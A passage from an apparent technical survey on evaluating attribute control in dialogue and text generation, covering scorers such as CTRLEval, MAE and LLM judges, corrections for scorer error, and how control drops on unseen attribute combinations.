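The weights make the formula look more complicated than it is. Multiplying β_j by s_j cancels w_j, so S is simply the total probability of the requested value's words divided by the total for all label words:

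S = (0.06 + 0.01) / (0.08 + 0.02) = 0.70

A pattern therefore counts for more if the model is likely to fill its gap with one of the label words. Ke and colleagues assume that such a pattern suits the text better. In the example, the second pattern has little influence because the model is unlikely to fill its gap with either "good" or "bad".

The formula doesn't correct for how common the label words are. If "good" is three times as likely as "bad" after a neutral text, that text will score 0.75 for positive sentiment. Ke and colleagues try to reduce such effects by using many patterns. For sentiment they combine 24 prompts with three pairs of words (good/bad, positive/negative and great/terrible), which makes 72 patterns, and for topic they use 32. This helps if the patterns are biased in different directions, but not if the positive word is more common in most of them.

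This kind of score can be more informative than a classifier's. Ke and colleagues compare two generated book reviews, both meant to be positive. One mostly summarises the plot before saying that the writer liked the book, and the other is enthusiastic throughout. Human raters gave them 3.8 and 4.6 out of 5. A trained sentiment classifier scored them almost the same (0.9982 and 0.9978), with the plot summary slightly ahead. CTRLEval gave them 0.93 and 0.99.

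Its main limitation is that somebody has to choose a word for every value. This is easy for sentiment and topic, the attributes Ke and colleagues tested, and probably for most emotions. It is harder for dialogue acts, since a model would hardly use "commissive" to fill a gap. It does not work for personas, because no single word stands for "I've four sisters" and the sum in the formula would have to cover thousands of sentences.

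### MAE: asking for a "yes"

MAE avoids the need for label words by putting the requested value into the input. It uses T5, a language model with two parts: an encoder that reads a text and a decoder that writes one. Scoring works as follows:

1. The encoder receives a soft prompt, followed by the reply.
2. The decoder receives a second soft prompt, the requested value and a template. For emotion, the template is "The emotion controls the response", followed by a blank.
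3. T5 calculates how likely each word is to fill the blank. The probability of "yes" is the score.

Scoring the coffee reply takes two runs, one with "happiness" and the emotion template, and one with "question" and the act template. For a persona, the value is a persona sentence, and the template contains "persona" instead of "emotion". Training changes only the soft prompts, not T5's own weights.

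The template is odd English, and a different wording could give different scores. Zeng and colleagues added the soft prompts so that training can make up for poor wording. Without them, MAE's scores for dialogue acts correlated negatively with human ratings.

MAE's input doesn't include the dialogue history, which matters most for dialogue acts. "Yes, at eight" is a commissive if the other speaker asked for a lift to the station, but an inform if they asked whether the shop is open. MAE gets the same input in both cases, so it has to return the same score.

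Zeng and colleagues say that MAE needs no additional large-scale labelled data, but they don't say which examples they trained the soft prompts on. MAE presumably needs replies paired with the wrong values to learn when not to answer "yes". If both the right and the wrong pairs came from the 18 seen combinations, MAE itself might have trouble scoring unseen ones.

They also don't say whether they compare the probability of "yes" with that of "no", which can change which reply scores higher. Suppose "yes" has a probability of 0.3 and "no" 0.1 for one reply, while both have 0.4 for another. The second reply scores higher on the probability of "yes" alone, at 0.4 against 0.3. But the first scores higher if we divide the probability of "yes" by the sum for both words, at 0.75 against 0.5.

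A similar scorer called UniEval does divide by the sum. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Unified Multi-Dimensional Evaluator for Text Generation*, built it to judge general qualities such as coherence and fluency, also with T5. It answers questions like "Is this a coherent summary to the document?", and the score is

P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

Its training data use human-written texts as examples for "yes" and damaged copies of them as examples for "no". To make an incoherent summary, for instance, the researchers replaced one sentence of a human-written summary with a sentence from a similar summary. They used 30,000 examples for each quality, half of them damaged. The same idea would work for attributes. A happy reply labelled "happiness" would be an example for "yes", and the same reply labelled "anger" would be an example for "no".

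Because of this uncertainty, MAE's scores are best compared only within one attribute. On unseen combinations, DCG scored 72.61 for emotion, 41.63 for acts and 30.42 for persona. Uncontrolled DialoGPT also scored far higher for emotion (60.46) than for acts (31.61) or persona (23.12), so DCG's scores don't show that it controlled emotion more than twice as well as persona. Its gains over DialoGPT are more similar, at 12, 10 and 7 points.

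MAE and UniEval are *text-to-text classifiers*, which answer a question about a text by generating a word. This helps with control because one format covers every attribute. A label such as "surprise" and a sentence such as "My mom is my best friend" go into the same place in the input, and the answer is "yes" in both cases. An ordinary classifier would need a new output for each new value, but a text-to-text classifier doesn't. The model still has to interpret the value correctly, though, and small models like T5 need training examples before their answers are useful.

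### LLM judges

Larger models can often do without that training. An *LLM judge* is a general-purpose language model given written instructions, such as "Does this reply ask a question? Answer yes or no." It usually writes the score directly, as a grade or a verdict, while MAE uses the probability of a word. *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2025), a survey, lists the main advantages: users can change the criterion by changing the instructions, and the model can give reasons for its score. The survey also notes that small changes to the instructions can alter the result, and that providers often update their models, which makes evaluations hard to repeat.

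Judges are now common in work on personas and style, but older measures are still used. *HyPE* (2026), on persona dialogue, reports BLEU, ROUGE-L (another overlap measure) and METEOR alongside grades from GPT-4o, which rates persona consistency, engagingness and relevance from 1 to 5. Zhang and Traum had two models grade each reply from 1 to 5 and also rank three replies to the same dialogue, since a ranking can separate replies that get the same grade. *PersonaFactory* (2026), which rewrites users' prompts in the style of invented personas, has judges answer yes or no on whether the rewrite adopts the style and whether it keeps the original intent. Four judges' average pass rates for style ranged from 78% to 93% on the same 100 rewrites, so the choice of judge alone can change a result by 15 percentage points.

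Asking a judge broadly whether a reply suits someone can also measure the wrong thing. Spohn and colleagues told a model to act as if it knew the user well, but gave it no information about the user. A judge of personalisation then scored its replies 1.78 on average, compared with 0.81 for ordinary replies. The model couldn't have adapted to anyone, so the judge must have rewarded something else, perhaps a warmer or more polished tone.

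Spohn and colleagues respond in two ways. They replace the broad question with narrow ones about single traits, such as how persuasive a reply is, where neither end of the scale is better. They also assign preferences to the simulated users at random. In one run, enthusiastic users may want persuasive replies, and in the next they may want the opposite. The reward for a reply *y* is

r = Σ p_j × J_j(y)

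where J_j(y) is the judge's score for trait *j*, and p_j is positive if the user wants the trait and negative if they don't. Suppose the judge overrates persuasiveness and gives every reply a score of 0.4 for it. A model that ignores the user then earns 0.4 when users want persuasive replies and −0.4 when they don't, which averages to zero. A positive average can only come from adapting to the user.

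This would be useful for attribute control as well. If researchers requested each of two opposite values equally often, a model that ignored the request would score 50% on average, whatever the scorer's bias. But the requests would also have to be independent of the conversation. In DailyDialog-CG they aren't, because they come from the human replies.

### Rules for length, format and language

Some attributes don't need a model to score them. If the request is for 70–90 words, a program can count the words. It can also count sentences or check whether a text is all in capitals. These checks take little compute, give the same result every time and don't give polished writing a higher score.

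Someone still has to define what to count. "Front door key" is three words in English but one in German ("Haustürschlüssel"), so 70–90 German words usually hold more content than the same number of English words. A program that ends a sentence at every full stop will count too many sentences in "Dr. Smith left at 5 p.m. on Friday." Language is even less clear-cut, because identifying it usually takes a statistical model. These models work well on paragraphs, but a short reply like "Okay, super!" could be English or German.

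Rules can also check parts of a style. *PersonaFactory* compares each rewrite's capitalisation and punctuation with the persona's profile. Capitalisation matched in 54.4% of cases and punctuation in 69.9%, both below the judges' pass rates for style. The comparison is rough because the rules checked the full set of rewrites and the judges saw only 100, but a judge may well accept a style as a whole when one of its features is missing.

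Other features only make sense as rates. A persona might use exclamation marks in a third of its messages, which can't be checked from a single message. *Back in Style* (2026) defines personas for simulated users in this way and checks whether each feature occurs as often as specified. The right frequency doesn't guarantee natural use, because a model could put exclamation marks in a third of its messages but choose messages where they sound out of place.

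Rules work least well when an attribute depends on meaning. A question mark is a fair sign of a question, but "Could you close the window?" is a directive in DailyDialog's terms, and "I'd love to know how you made this" is a request for information with no question mark. To check whether a reply is angry, in German and 70–90 words long, we need a word counter, a language identifier and, because anger depends on meaning, a classifier or judge.

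## Checking the scorer and combining scores across attributes

Scorers make mistakes, which can look like failures of the model. Researchers therefore ask people to rate a sample of outputs, then calculate the correlation between the automatic scores and those ratings. A correlation of 1 means the two rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

### Human ratings of MAE and CTRLEval

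To test MAE, Zeng and colleagues drew 100 random examples from their two datasets and collected three replies to each. One came from CTRL, one from DCG and one from a version of DCG trained without its disentanglement loss, a training term meant to keep different combinations apart. Five annotators rated each reply for control. A reply got a 1 if it didn't fit the requested value at all, a 2 if it fitted in meaning but had no explicit word for the value, and a 3 if it contained clear attribute words. The agreement between annotators was 0.63 on DailyDialog-CG and 0.58 on ConvAI2-CG. These are the Pearson correlations between each scorer and the annotators' average rating:

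| Scorer | Emotion | Dialogue act | Persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| CTRLEval | 0.69 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Classifier | 0.52 | 0.39 | – |
| Embedding similarity | – | – | −0.07 |
| Entailment model | – | – | −0.09 |
| MAE without trained prompts | 0.37 | −0.28 | −0.05 |

CTRLEval does as well as MAE on emotion but far worse on acts, perhaps because it is hard to find a word for each act that a model would use to fill a gap. MAE's lead over the act classifier is less certain than it appears from the table, because the classifier is marginally ahead (0.40 against 0.39) on Kendall's correlation, which considers only the order of the replies.

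Zeng and colleagues also tried two other templates, including "The response is about the emotion" followed by a blank. With trained soft prompts, the new wording changed the correlations by less than 0.03. Without trained soft prompts, the correlation for emotion fell from 0.37 to 0.12 with one new template and 0.04 with the other, and the correlation for acts stayed near −0.3 with all three templates. So T5 can hardly do this task before training, and MAE's quality depends on the examples used to train its prompts.

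Ke and colleagues tested CTRLEval on a larger sample of 360 texts for sentiment and 960 for topic, written by four models. Crowdworkers gave each text five ratings from 1 to 5. Every batch included a text the researchers had damaged, such as by shuffling its sentences, and they discarded the ratings of anyone who preferred it to the others. CTRLEval's correlation with the remaining ratings was 0.29 for sentiment and 0.52 for topic.

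The same scorer's correlation was 0.29 for sentiment in one study and 0.69 for emotion in the other. Correlations from different studies aren't comparable, because they depend on the texts and the rating scale as well as the scorer. Ke and colleagues' texts were about 55 words long, while the dialogue replies were much shorter. Zeng and colleagues' scale may also have raised the correlation, because it gives higher ratings for explicit attribute words, which a method based on word probabilities probably detects most easily.

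### What the test of MAE can show

The scale mixes whether a reply shows the requested value with how openly it does so. "You did all this for me?" could be a happy question, but it would get a 2 for happiness because it has no happy word. "I'm so happy! Are you happy?" would get a 3. For personas, the top rating goes to replies that repeat words from the persona. A scorer could therefore correlate well with the ratings by spotting keywords. The ratings show that MAE detects openly expressed values, but they are weaker evidence that it recognises subtle ones.

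The sample is also small. With 100 independent replies, a measured correlation of 0.68 is compatible with true values from about 0.56 to 0.77, and one of 0.52 with values from about 0.37 to 0.65. Having three replies per example narrows these ranges, but replies to the same conversation aren't independent. MAE's advantage on emotion and acts is therefore plausible but not firmly established, though its advantage on personas is too large for chance to explain.

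The ratings can also show whether the scorers rank the three systems as people do. For emotion and acts, both MAE and the classifiers do so on the full test set. For personas, people rated CTRL slightly above DCG without the loss (1.70 against 1.61), but all three automatic measures put CTRL last.

The larger problem is that the annotators and the classifier disagree about acts. The annotators gave DCG's replies an average act rating of 2.85 out of 3. At most 7.5% of those ratings can have been a 1, so the annotators thought nearly all of the replies fitted the requested act. But the classifier found the requested act in only 38.98% of DCG's replies to unseen combinations. The annotators may have been lenient, since almost any reply informs someone of something, or the classifier may have rejected many good replies. Until someone finds out which, act accuracy is safer for ranking systems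 than for estimating how often a model does what the user asked.

Zeng and colleagues do not report separate correlations for seen and unseen combinations, which is the most important check for compositional generalisation. They could have split their sample this way. Ke and colleagues did something similar when they calculated CTRLEval's correlation separately for each of the four models that wrote the texts, to see whether it scored some models' texts more accurately than others'.

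### How scorer error shrinks a gap

Even a scorer that is equally good on all combinations distorts the compositional gap. Let *t* be the true share of replies with the requested value, *a* the scorer's accuracy and *k* the number of values. If the scorer's errors spread evenly over the other values, it accepts a wrong reply with probability (1 − a)/(k − 1), and

measured share = a × t + (1 − t) × (1 − a)/(k − 1)

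Take the two DailyDialog evaluators of Shin and colleagues, with accuracies of 89.66% for emotion and 80.60% for acts. Suppose a model's true control is 70% on seen combinations and 60% on unseen ones:

| | Emotion (6 values) | Dialogue act (4 values) |
|---|---|---|
| Measured on seen combinations | 63.38% | 58.36% |
| Measured on unseen combinations | 54.62% | 50.95% |
| Measured gap | 8.76 points | 7.41 points |

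The true gap of 10 points appears as about 8.8 points for emotion and 7.4 for acts. The two attributes would seem to differ in how well they recombine, although only their scorers differ. The relative gap changes less, from 14.3% to 12.7% for acts, because the score on seen combinations falls too.

Errors are unlikely to be spread evenly in practice. An evaluator that always answered "happiness" would be right on about 74% of DailyDialog's emotional utterances. Only 1% of them express fear, so an evaluator could misjudge every fearful reply and lose just one percentage point of accuracy. An overall accuracy of 89.66% is therefore weak evidence of how well the evaluator would judge a held-out combination such as (fear, commissive).

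### When the scorer is worse on unseen combinations

If the scorer is less accurate on unseen combinations, it can produce a gap out of nothing. Suppose a model's true control of acts is 70% on both seen and unseen combinations. The scorer is right 80.6% of the time on the seen ones but only 70% of the time on the unseen ones. The measured shares are then

seen: 0.7 × 0.806 + 0.3 × 0.065 = 58.4%

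unseen: 0.7 × 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 52.0%

This looks like a drop of more than six points, even though control hasn't changed. Conversely, a scorer that accepts too many replies to unseen combinations can hide a real gap.

Such differences are likely because unseen combinations are often rare, so the scorer had few examples of them. If researchers train the scorer on the same 18 combinations as the model, the scorer also has to generalise to new combinations. For example, it may have learned to recognise surprise mainly from statements and then miss it in a question. Zeng and colleagues describe their classifiers as independently trained but don't say whether the training data included the six held-out combinations.

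Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, gives an exact formula for this distortion. In each group, let α be the share of wrong replies that the scorer accepts and β the share of correct replies that it rejects. The scorer's net error in that group is

b = α(1 − t) − βt

and the measured gap differs from the true gap by b(seen) − b(unseen). In the example, *b* is −11.6 points for seen combinations and −18.0 for unseen ones, which accounts for the whole apparent drop.

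Crayton also found such a distortion in real data, though from a different task. Six models answered questions about films, cities and scientists that don't exist, and follow-up prompts put different kinds of pressure on them. An automatic scorer checked the responses for made-up claims. On a balanced sample of 288 responses, the scorer's F1, which combines false alarms and misses into one number, was a respectable 0.916. But its false-alarm rate ranged from 2.6% under one kind of prompt to 33.3% under another. With only 48 responses for each kind of prompt, this spread could be due to chance.

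Better evidence comes from 300 matched cases, in which the same model answered the same question under different prompts. According to the automatic scorer, expressing confidence in the model's knowledge raised the rate of made-up claims by 9.3 points compared with a neutral prompt. According to a second scorer that served as the reference, it rose by only 2.3 points, which could be chance. Two other comparisons kept their direction, although one shrank from 11.3 to 7.0 points. The reference was itself a language model, so the study shows that two automatic scorers can disagree about a difference, not which of them is right. (A third model also found 2.3 points.)

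### Labelling a sample from the unseen combinations

The remedy is to have people label a sample of outputs from the unseen combinations, and another from the seen ones, and to measure the scorer's errors in each group separately. Researchers can then correct the scores. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes the standard method, the Rogan–Gladen estimator from medical statistics:

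corrected share = (measured share − α) / (1 − α − β)

In the example, the unseen combinations have α = 0.10 and β = 0.30, which gives (0.52 − 0.10)/0.60 = 70%. The seen combinations also give 70%, so the false gap disappears.

The correction works only if α and β are the same in the labelled sample as in the outputs being scored. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) compares it with PPI++, which uses human labels for outputs of the model being tested. PPI++ needs new labels for every model, while a labelled sample for the Rogan–Gladen correction can be reused across models as long as the scorer's error rates stay stable. Assuming this is risky if one model writes "I'm so happy" and another expresses happiness more subtly.

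If a scorer is right 80% of the time, 100 human labels estimate its accuracy to within about 8 points, and 400 labels to within about 4. When Crayton used 48 labels per prompt to correct one difference, the estimate fell from 11.3 to 3.2 points, with a 95% interval from −14.6 to 19.7. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) criticises publishing a judge's raw score without an interval. The interval for a compositional gap should include the uncertainty about the scorer in both groups. With enough human labels, it may be simpler to calculate the gap directly from them.

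The human labels also contain errors. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that when these labels are treated as the truth, the evaluation measures a scorer's agreement with the annotator, and the annotator's mistakes carry over into the corrected result. Since DailyDialog's annotators disagreed about a fifth of the time, having several people label each reply would help.

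DailyDialog-CG allows a first test of the scorer without new labeling. Its 1,970 test examples contain labeled human replies, all from the six held-out combinations, while its 1,390 validation examples come from seen combinations. Comparing the scorer's performance on the two sets would show whether it is weaker on the unseen combinations. The scorer must not have trained on either set. If it does equally well on both, people should still label some generated replies, because models make different mistakes from human writers.

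### How reliable LLM judges are

LLM judges need no training data for each attribute, so they avoid the problem of a classifier trained on only some combinations. But researchers have to choose a model, a prompt and a rating scale. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested how much these choices affect the results. They combined ten models, three levels of prompt detail and four scales into 120 designs for each attribute. Each design rated 501 sentences for sentiment or 521 for toxicity. Between 10 and 15 people also rated each sentence from 1 to 7.

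On average, the judges' mean rating for a design differed from the human mean by 0.11 points. The judges were less accurate on individual sentences. Their average error was 0.37 points for sentiment, and for toxicity it exceeded 0.5 in 83% of the designs.

The rating scale mattered most for toxicity, where changing it moved a judge's mean rating by up to 0.93 points. A scale from −3 to 3 raised the ratings by 0.31 points on average, probably because the judges took 0 to mean "neutral" instead of the middle of the range. More detailed prompts reduced the average bias for toxicity from 0.21 to 0.12 points but made almost no difference for sentiment. Each model also had its own tendency to rate too high or too low. A comparison of seen and unseen combinations should therefore use the same judge, prompt and scale for both.

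In a separate task, the judges graded answers to difficult exam questions as right or wrong, given the correct answer. Their accuracy averaged 96.5% and hardly varied with the prompt, but the type of error did. Wrong answers that the judges accepted made up 81% of their errors with the shortest prompt and 52% with the longest. For attribute control, such a shift could change the measured gap even if the judge's accuracy stayed the same, because accepting a wrong reply raises the score and rejecting a correct one lowers it.

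Vaugrante and Hagendorff also compared the judges with existing classifiers. For toxicity, the judges' average bias was 0.16 points, compared with 0.82 for Perspective API and 1.03 for Detoxify, two widely used trained classifiers. Part of this difference may arise because the classifiers estimate the probability that a text is toxic, which the researchers rescaled to represent how toxic it is. For sentiment, two tools based on word lists and rules had slightly less average bias than the judges, but larger errors on individual sentences. The researchers didn't test a classifier trained on the same kind of text as the test sentences, so their results don't show whether a judge would outperform the DailyDialog evaluators.

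#### Agreement, position and rankings

High agreement with people can be less impressive than it looks, since a judge may agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If Shin and colleagues' evaluators use each label as often as it occurs in DailyDialog, they would agree with the human labels by chance 57% of the time for the six emotions and 32% for the four acts. The evaluators' accuracies of 89.66% and 80.60% would then correspond to kappas of about 0.76 and 0.71.

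*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports kappa for 21 judges on three benchmarks, based on about 541,000 choices of the better of two replies. On MT-Bench, the judges agreed with people 79–85% of the time, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the difference to chance agreement. Chance agreement can't be the whole explanation, because with three equally common verdicts, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.77. The percentages also leave out comparisons that people called a tie, and this omission probably accounts for much of the remaining difference.

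The study also measured position bias, the tendency to prefer whichever reply comes first or second. Most judges had little of it, but Qwen 3 8B chose one position about 69% of the time, compared with the 50% expected without bias. It was also among the most consistent judges, with a reliability of 0.992 when it repeated the same comparisons, so consistency doesn't prove that a judge is right. Position bias can only affect a judge that compares replies, as in "Which reply is happier?", and not one that looks at a single reply at a time. The remedy is to ask in both orders.

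Judges ranked differently on different benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, where the task is to recognise correct answers. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) likewise found no judge that was best on all four of its datasets. Swapping the order of two replies changed 32% of the smallest judge's verdicts, and 12–15% even for the MiniMax models, which were among the stronger judges. A good result on a general benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a judge can recognise a particular combination of attributes, such as a sad promise.

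Using several judges helps if they make different errors. Yang and colleagues asked the same small model five times instead of once, but its accuracy rose only from 46.3% to 48.2% because it mostly repeated its mistakes. Vaugrante and Hagendorff averaged three different models, which reduced the deviation from human ratings by 35–37%. Models that rate too high partly cancel out those that rate too low. Averaging doesn't correct errors the models share, and Yang and colleagues found that even mixed groups of judges did worse than they would have if their errors were independent.

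#### What the judge and the raters understand by the question

All these tests assume that the human ratings measure the right thing, an assumption that *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) questions. It examines how three studies used SummEval, a collection of human-rated summaries, to test LLM judges on fluency. The original annotators compared five summaries at a time on a scale from 1 to 5. The later studies gave their judges different definitions of fluency or none, and used scales such as 1–3 and 1–100. A high correlation between the judges' scores and the human ratings therefore doesn't show that both rated the same quality.

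Chehbouni and colleagues also cite evidence that LLM judges apply their own version of a criterion instead of the written definition, and mix up criteria such as fluency and relevance. In attribute control, a judge might rate a fluent reply as happier than a clumsy one. Researchers can test for this by giving the judge fluent replies that show the wrong attribute value and clumsy replies that show the right one. It also helps to give the judge the same definition the annotators were given. Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite an analysis of text-generation papers in which fewer than 8% of the studies that used an LLM judge explicitly validated it against human ratings.

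### One score for several attributes

After scoring each attribute, researchers often want a single number for the whole combination. Suppose a model gets the emotion right in 90% of its replies and the dialogue act in 80%. The choice of formula then gives different answers:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean | 85% |
| Harmonic mean | 84.7% |
| Share of replies with both values right | between 70% and 80% |
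| The same share if errors are independent | 72% |

With the arithmetic mean, a model can make up for a weak score on one attribute with a strong score on another. The harmonic mean penalises uneven scores. For 90% and 80%, it is 2/(1/0.9 + 1/0.8), or 84.7%, which is close to the arithmetic mean of 85%. For 100% and 70%, the arithmetic mean is still 85%, but the harmonic mean is 82.4%. Neither mean measures how many replies meet the whole request.

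To find the share of replies with both the right emotion and the right act, we need to know how often the two errors occur in the same reply. The model gets 10% of the emotions and 20% of the acts wrong. The share is 70% if no reply has both errors, and 80% if every reply with the wrong emotion also has the wrong act. Multiplying 0.9 by 0.8 gives 72%, which is correct only if the errors are independent. Independence is doubtful for a method in which the attributes compete, such as separately trained prompts placed in a row.

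The range can be wide for published results. On the unseen combinations of DailyDialog-CG, CTRL's accuracy was 67.34% for emotion and 33.50% for acts, so the share of its replies that got both right could be anywhere from 0.8% to 33.5%. DCG's accuracies were 70.66% and 38.98%, which put its share between 9.6% and 39.0%. DCG is better on each attribute, but these figures alone don't prove that it meets the whole request more often than CTRL. Zeng and colleagues could have calculated the share from the verdicts on each reply, but they published only the separate accuracies.

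The choice of formula also affects the compositional gap. Suppose the model that scores 90% and 80% on seen combinations scores 85% and 70% on unseen ones. The mean falls by 7.5 points, from 85% to 77.5%, a relative gap of 8.8%. If errors are independent, the share of outputs with both attributes right falls by 12.5 points, from 72% to 59.5%, a relative gap of 17.4%. The two measures differ more with more attributes. A model that gets each of five attributes right 90% of the time has a mean of 90%, but it gets all five right only 59% of the time if errors are independent.

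The share of fully correct replies is the better headline number because the question is whether a model can produce the whole combination. But it gives a reply with four of five values right the same score as one with none, so researchers should also report the accuracy for each attribute. It also compounds scorer errors. With the two DailyDialog evaluators, a model that always did what was asked would score only about 72% if the evaluators' errors were independent.

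None of these formulas suits MAE's raw scores, because an average of 0.4 for acts doesn't mean the same as 0.4 for emotion. Anyone applying them would first have to use human labels to choose a cut-off for each attribute. For personas, requiring every value makes little sense even with cut-offs.

### Relevance and fluency alongside control

A model could get a perfect control score for (surprise, question) by answering everything with "Wow! Really?" MAE wouldn't detect this because its input doesn't include the conversation. Control scores therefore need to be read together with measures of relevance (whether the reply suits the conversation) and fluency (whether it is well-formed language).

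There is often a trade-off between control and quality. In Shin and colleagues' method, a temperature setting affects how much weight the attribute classifier gets. Raising it from 1 to 10 increased emotion accuracy from 82.82% to 85.69%, but lowered the grammar score from 90.30 to 89.57. To compare methods fairly, Shin and colleagues adjusted each one until its grammar score matched the uncontrolled model's, then compared accuracy. The same approach would suit comparisons between seen and unseen combinations, because a model that keeps its control on unseen combinations but whose replies become ungrammatical has still failed to generalise.

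A fluency score can't replace a control score. Perplexity, which measures how predictable a text is for a language model, had a rank correlation of only 0.11 with people's ratings of topic control in the study by Ke and colleagues. CTRLEval separately scores control, coherence within a text, and consistency with the text's opening words.

Zeng and colleagues asked their annotators to rate fluency and relevance from 1 to 5. On DailyDialog-CG, DCG got 4.42 for fluency and 3.89 for relevance, compared with 4.19 and 3.35 for CTRL. On ConvAI2-CG, the two models got almost equal scores on both measures. So DCG's better control didn't reduce fluency or relevance, at least in this sample.

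Human ratings of control can also differ from automatic scores. Shin and colleagues had three experts rate replies from one of their baselines, with and without their method added. The automatic evaluators had found a gain of 2.88 percentage points for emotion but only 0.60 for acts. The experts saw about the same improvement in both, 0.37 and 0.38 points on a scale from 1 to 5. They also rated the replies as more sensible with the method added, by 0.40 points for emotion and 0.58 for acts, while the automatic grammar score had barely changed. These ratings are only a rough guide because they cover ten conversations per attribute value, but they suggest the automatic scores missed part of the improvement.

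## How far control drops on unseen combinations, and why

Zeng and colleagues made the first measurements in 2023, when they fine-tuned DialoGPT, a model with 117 million parameters, on DailyDialog-CG. On seen combinations, their CTRL produced the requested emotion in 71.27% of replies and the requested dialogue act in 43.15%. On unseen combinations, these figures fell to 67.34% and 33.50%, relative drops of about 6% and 22%.

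Part of this drop is unrelated to combining values. Zeng and colleagues also fine-tuned a model without control codes, and it too scored higher on seen combinations, even though it was never told which combination to produce. It had trained only on replies with the 18 seen combinations and presumably kept writing similar ones, which are more likely to match the requested combination when it is one of the 18. CTRL trained on the same replies, so subtracting the other model's drop from CTRL's would give a fairer estimate of CTRL's failure to combine values.

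### Ten methods on four review datasets

Zhong and colleagues ran a larger comparison in 2024. The table gives accuracy averaged over the attributes and datasets of CompMCTG, with half of the combinations left out of training where possible (the ACD protocol). Text generated without regard to the request would average 40.8%, so the last column shows how much of the accuracy above that level each method lost.

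| Method | How it controls text | Seen | Unseen | Loss above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTRL | joint training | 77.83% | 69.96% | 21% |
| Contrastive Prefix | joint training | 81.15% | 69.84% | 28% |
| DCG | joint training | 78.43% | 67.70% | 29% |
| CatPrompt | joint training | 60.53% | 48.25% | 62% |
| Distribution-Lens | separate training | 85.54% | 49.52% | 81% |
| Prior Control | separate training | 78.24% | 50.05% | 75% |
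| FUDGE | classifier | 57.17% | 41.49% | 96% |
| PPLM | classifier | 42.25% | 39.60% | – |
| LLaMA-2 7B | examples in the prompt | 62.98% | 42.11% | 94% |
| ChatGPT | examples in the prompt | 57.13% | 49.75% | 45% |

Distribution-Lens has the best score on seen combinations but one of the largest drops on unseen ones, so choosing a method by its score on seen combinations would mean picking one that fails on new ones. It fails even when only one combination is missing from training. In the Hold-Out protocol, which tests this case, its accuracy fell from 84.84% on seen combinations to 55.58% on unseen ones, while CTRL's fell from 78.89% to 75.09%.

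Human ratings also drop, so the decline isn't just an error of the automatic scorers. Three annotators rated how well texts matched the whole requested combination, on a scale from 1 to 5. On the ACD splits, Distribution-Lens fell from 4.44 on seen combinations to 2.42 on unseen ones, and CTRL fell from 3.80 to 3.55, though each figure is based on only ten texts per dataset.

The drop varies widely between attributes, which the averages don't show. On the ACD splits of YELP, CTRL's accuracy fell from 91.76% to 88.06% for sentiment and from 90.46% to 80.03% for tense. For grammatical person it fell from 74.35% to 55.81%, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

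The results for LLaMA-2 and ChatGPT are the hardest to interpret, because the prompts used codes for the values and often lacked an example of a requested value. But missing examples can't explain everything. When one combination of Mixture was left out, LLaMA-2's topic accuracy fell from 84.54% to 27.86%, where chance is 25%. At least 54% of the prompts should still have contained an example with the right topic. If LLaMA-2 had matched its earlier accuracy on those and guessed on the rest, it would have scored at least 57%. For seen combinations, all five examples showed the right topic, but LLaMA-2 apparently couldn't learn what a code meant when only one of the five did. Learning a code from examples is a different skill from following a request in ordinary words.

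### Newer models

All of these models are old. Most of the methods in the comparison control GPT-2 Medium, from 2019, and the ChatGPT version is from June 2023. The figures are useful for comparing methods, but they are weak evidence of how well the models in use at the end of 2026 can be controlled.

Bing and Shao's 2026 study is the closest repetition, using Fyelp with models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. Their encoder turns each training text into a code with a separate part for each attribute, and a generator learns to write text from these codes. A small network learns the average code of each seen combination and predicts one for an unseen combination. Accuracy fell from 81.7% on seen combinations to 76.10% on the unseen one with LLaMA-3.2 1B, and from 67.7% to 55.18% with the smallest GPT-2. Only one combination was unseen, so these drops may partly reflect how hard that combination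 is.

On the ACD split, the same method scored 69.53% on unseen combinations with LLaMA-3.2 1B, while CTRL scored 65.31% with GPT-2 Medium. The method scored only 59.52% with GPT-2 Medium, so its lead over CTRL comes from the newer model. Size alone doesn't explain the improvement, because the method scored only 60.48% with the larger Qwen-2.5 1.5B.

Other recent work gives less information about how far control drops. For example, *Towards Lightweight, Adaptive and Attribute-Aware Multi-Aspect Controllable Text Generation* (2025) includes sample outputs for combinations missing from the CoDI-Eval benchmark, but individual samples can't show how often control fails.

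### Does the model copy a familiar combination?

Zhong and colleagues attribute the drop in control to overfitting. They think a model treats a new combination like the most similar one in its training data. For example, a model trained on (positive, sport, past) and asked for (positive, sport, present) may write "The book sparked my love for sports", which is in the past tense.

Zeng and colleagues also suspect overfitting, because CTRL beat the model without codes on seen dialogue acts but did worse on unseen ones (33.50% against 35.66%). With 1,970 test replies, a two-point difference could easily be due to chance.

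Published results for YELP allow a better check of whether CTRL copies the nearest seen combination. When one of YELP's eight combinations is missing from training, the nearest seen ones share two of its three values. If CTRL always copied one of these neighbours, it would get two attributes right as often as usual and write the opposite value for the third. Its average accuracy would then be between 57% and 69%, based on its accuracies on seen combinations and depending on which attribute was wrong. CTRL actually scored 82.02%, so it can't have copied a neighbour most of the time.

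With only two training combinations, the average looks more like copying. Always choosing the nearer of the two would give 61.8%, and CTRL scored 64.06%. But the separate attributes don't fit:

| YELP, two training combinations | Sentiment | Person | Tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTRL on seen combinations | 90.05% | 76.55% | 89.73% |
| Expected from copying the nearer one | 63.4% | 58.9% | 63.2% |
| CTRL on unseen combinations | 81.90% | 47.54% | 62.73% |

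CTRL mostly followed the sentiment label and lost control of person. This would happen if it often chose the training combination with the requested sentiment, even when the other combination shared more attribute values with the request.

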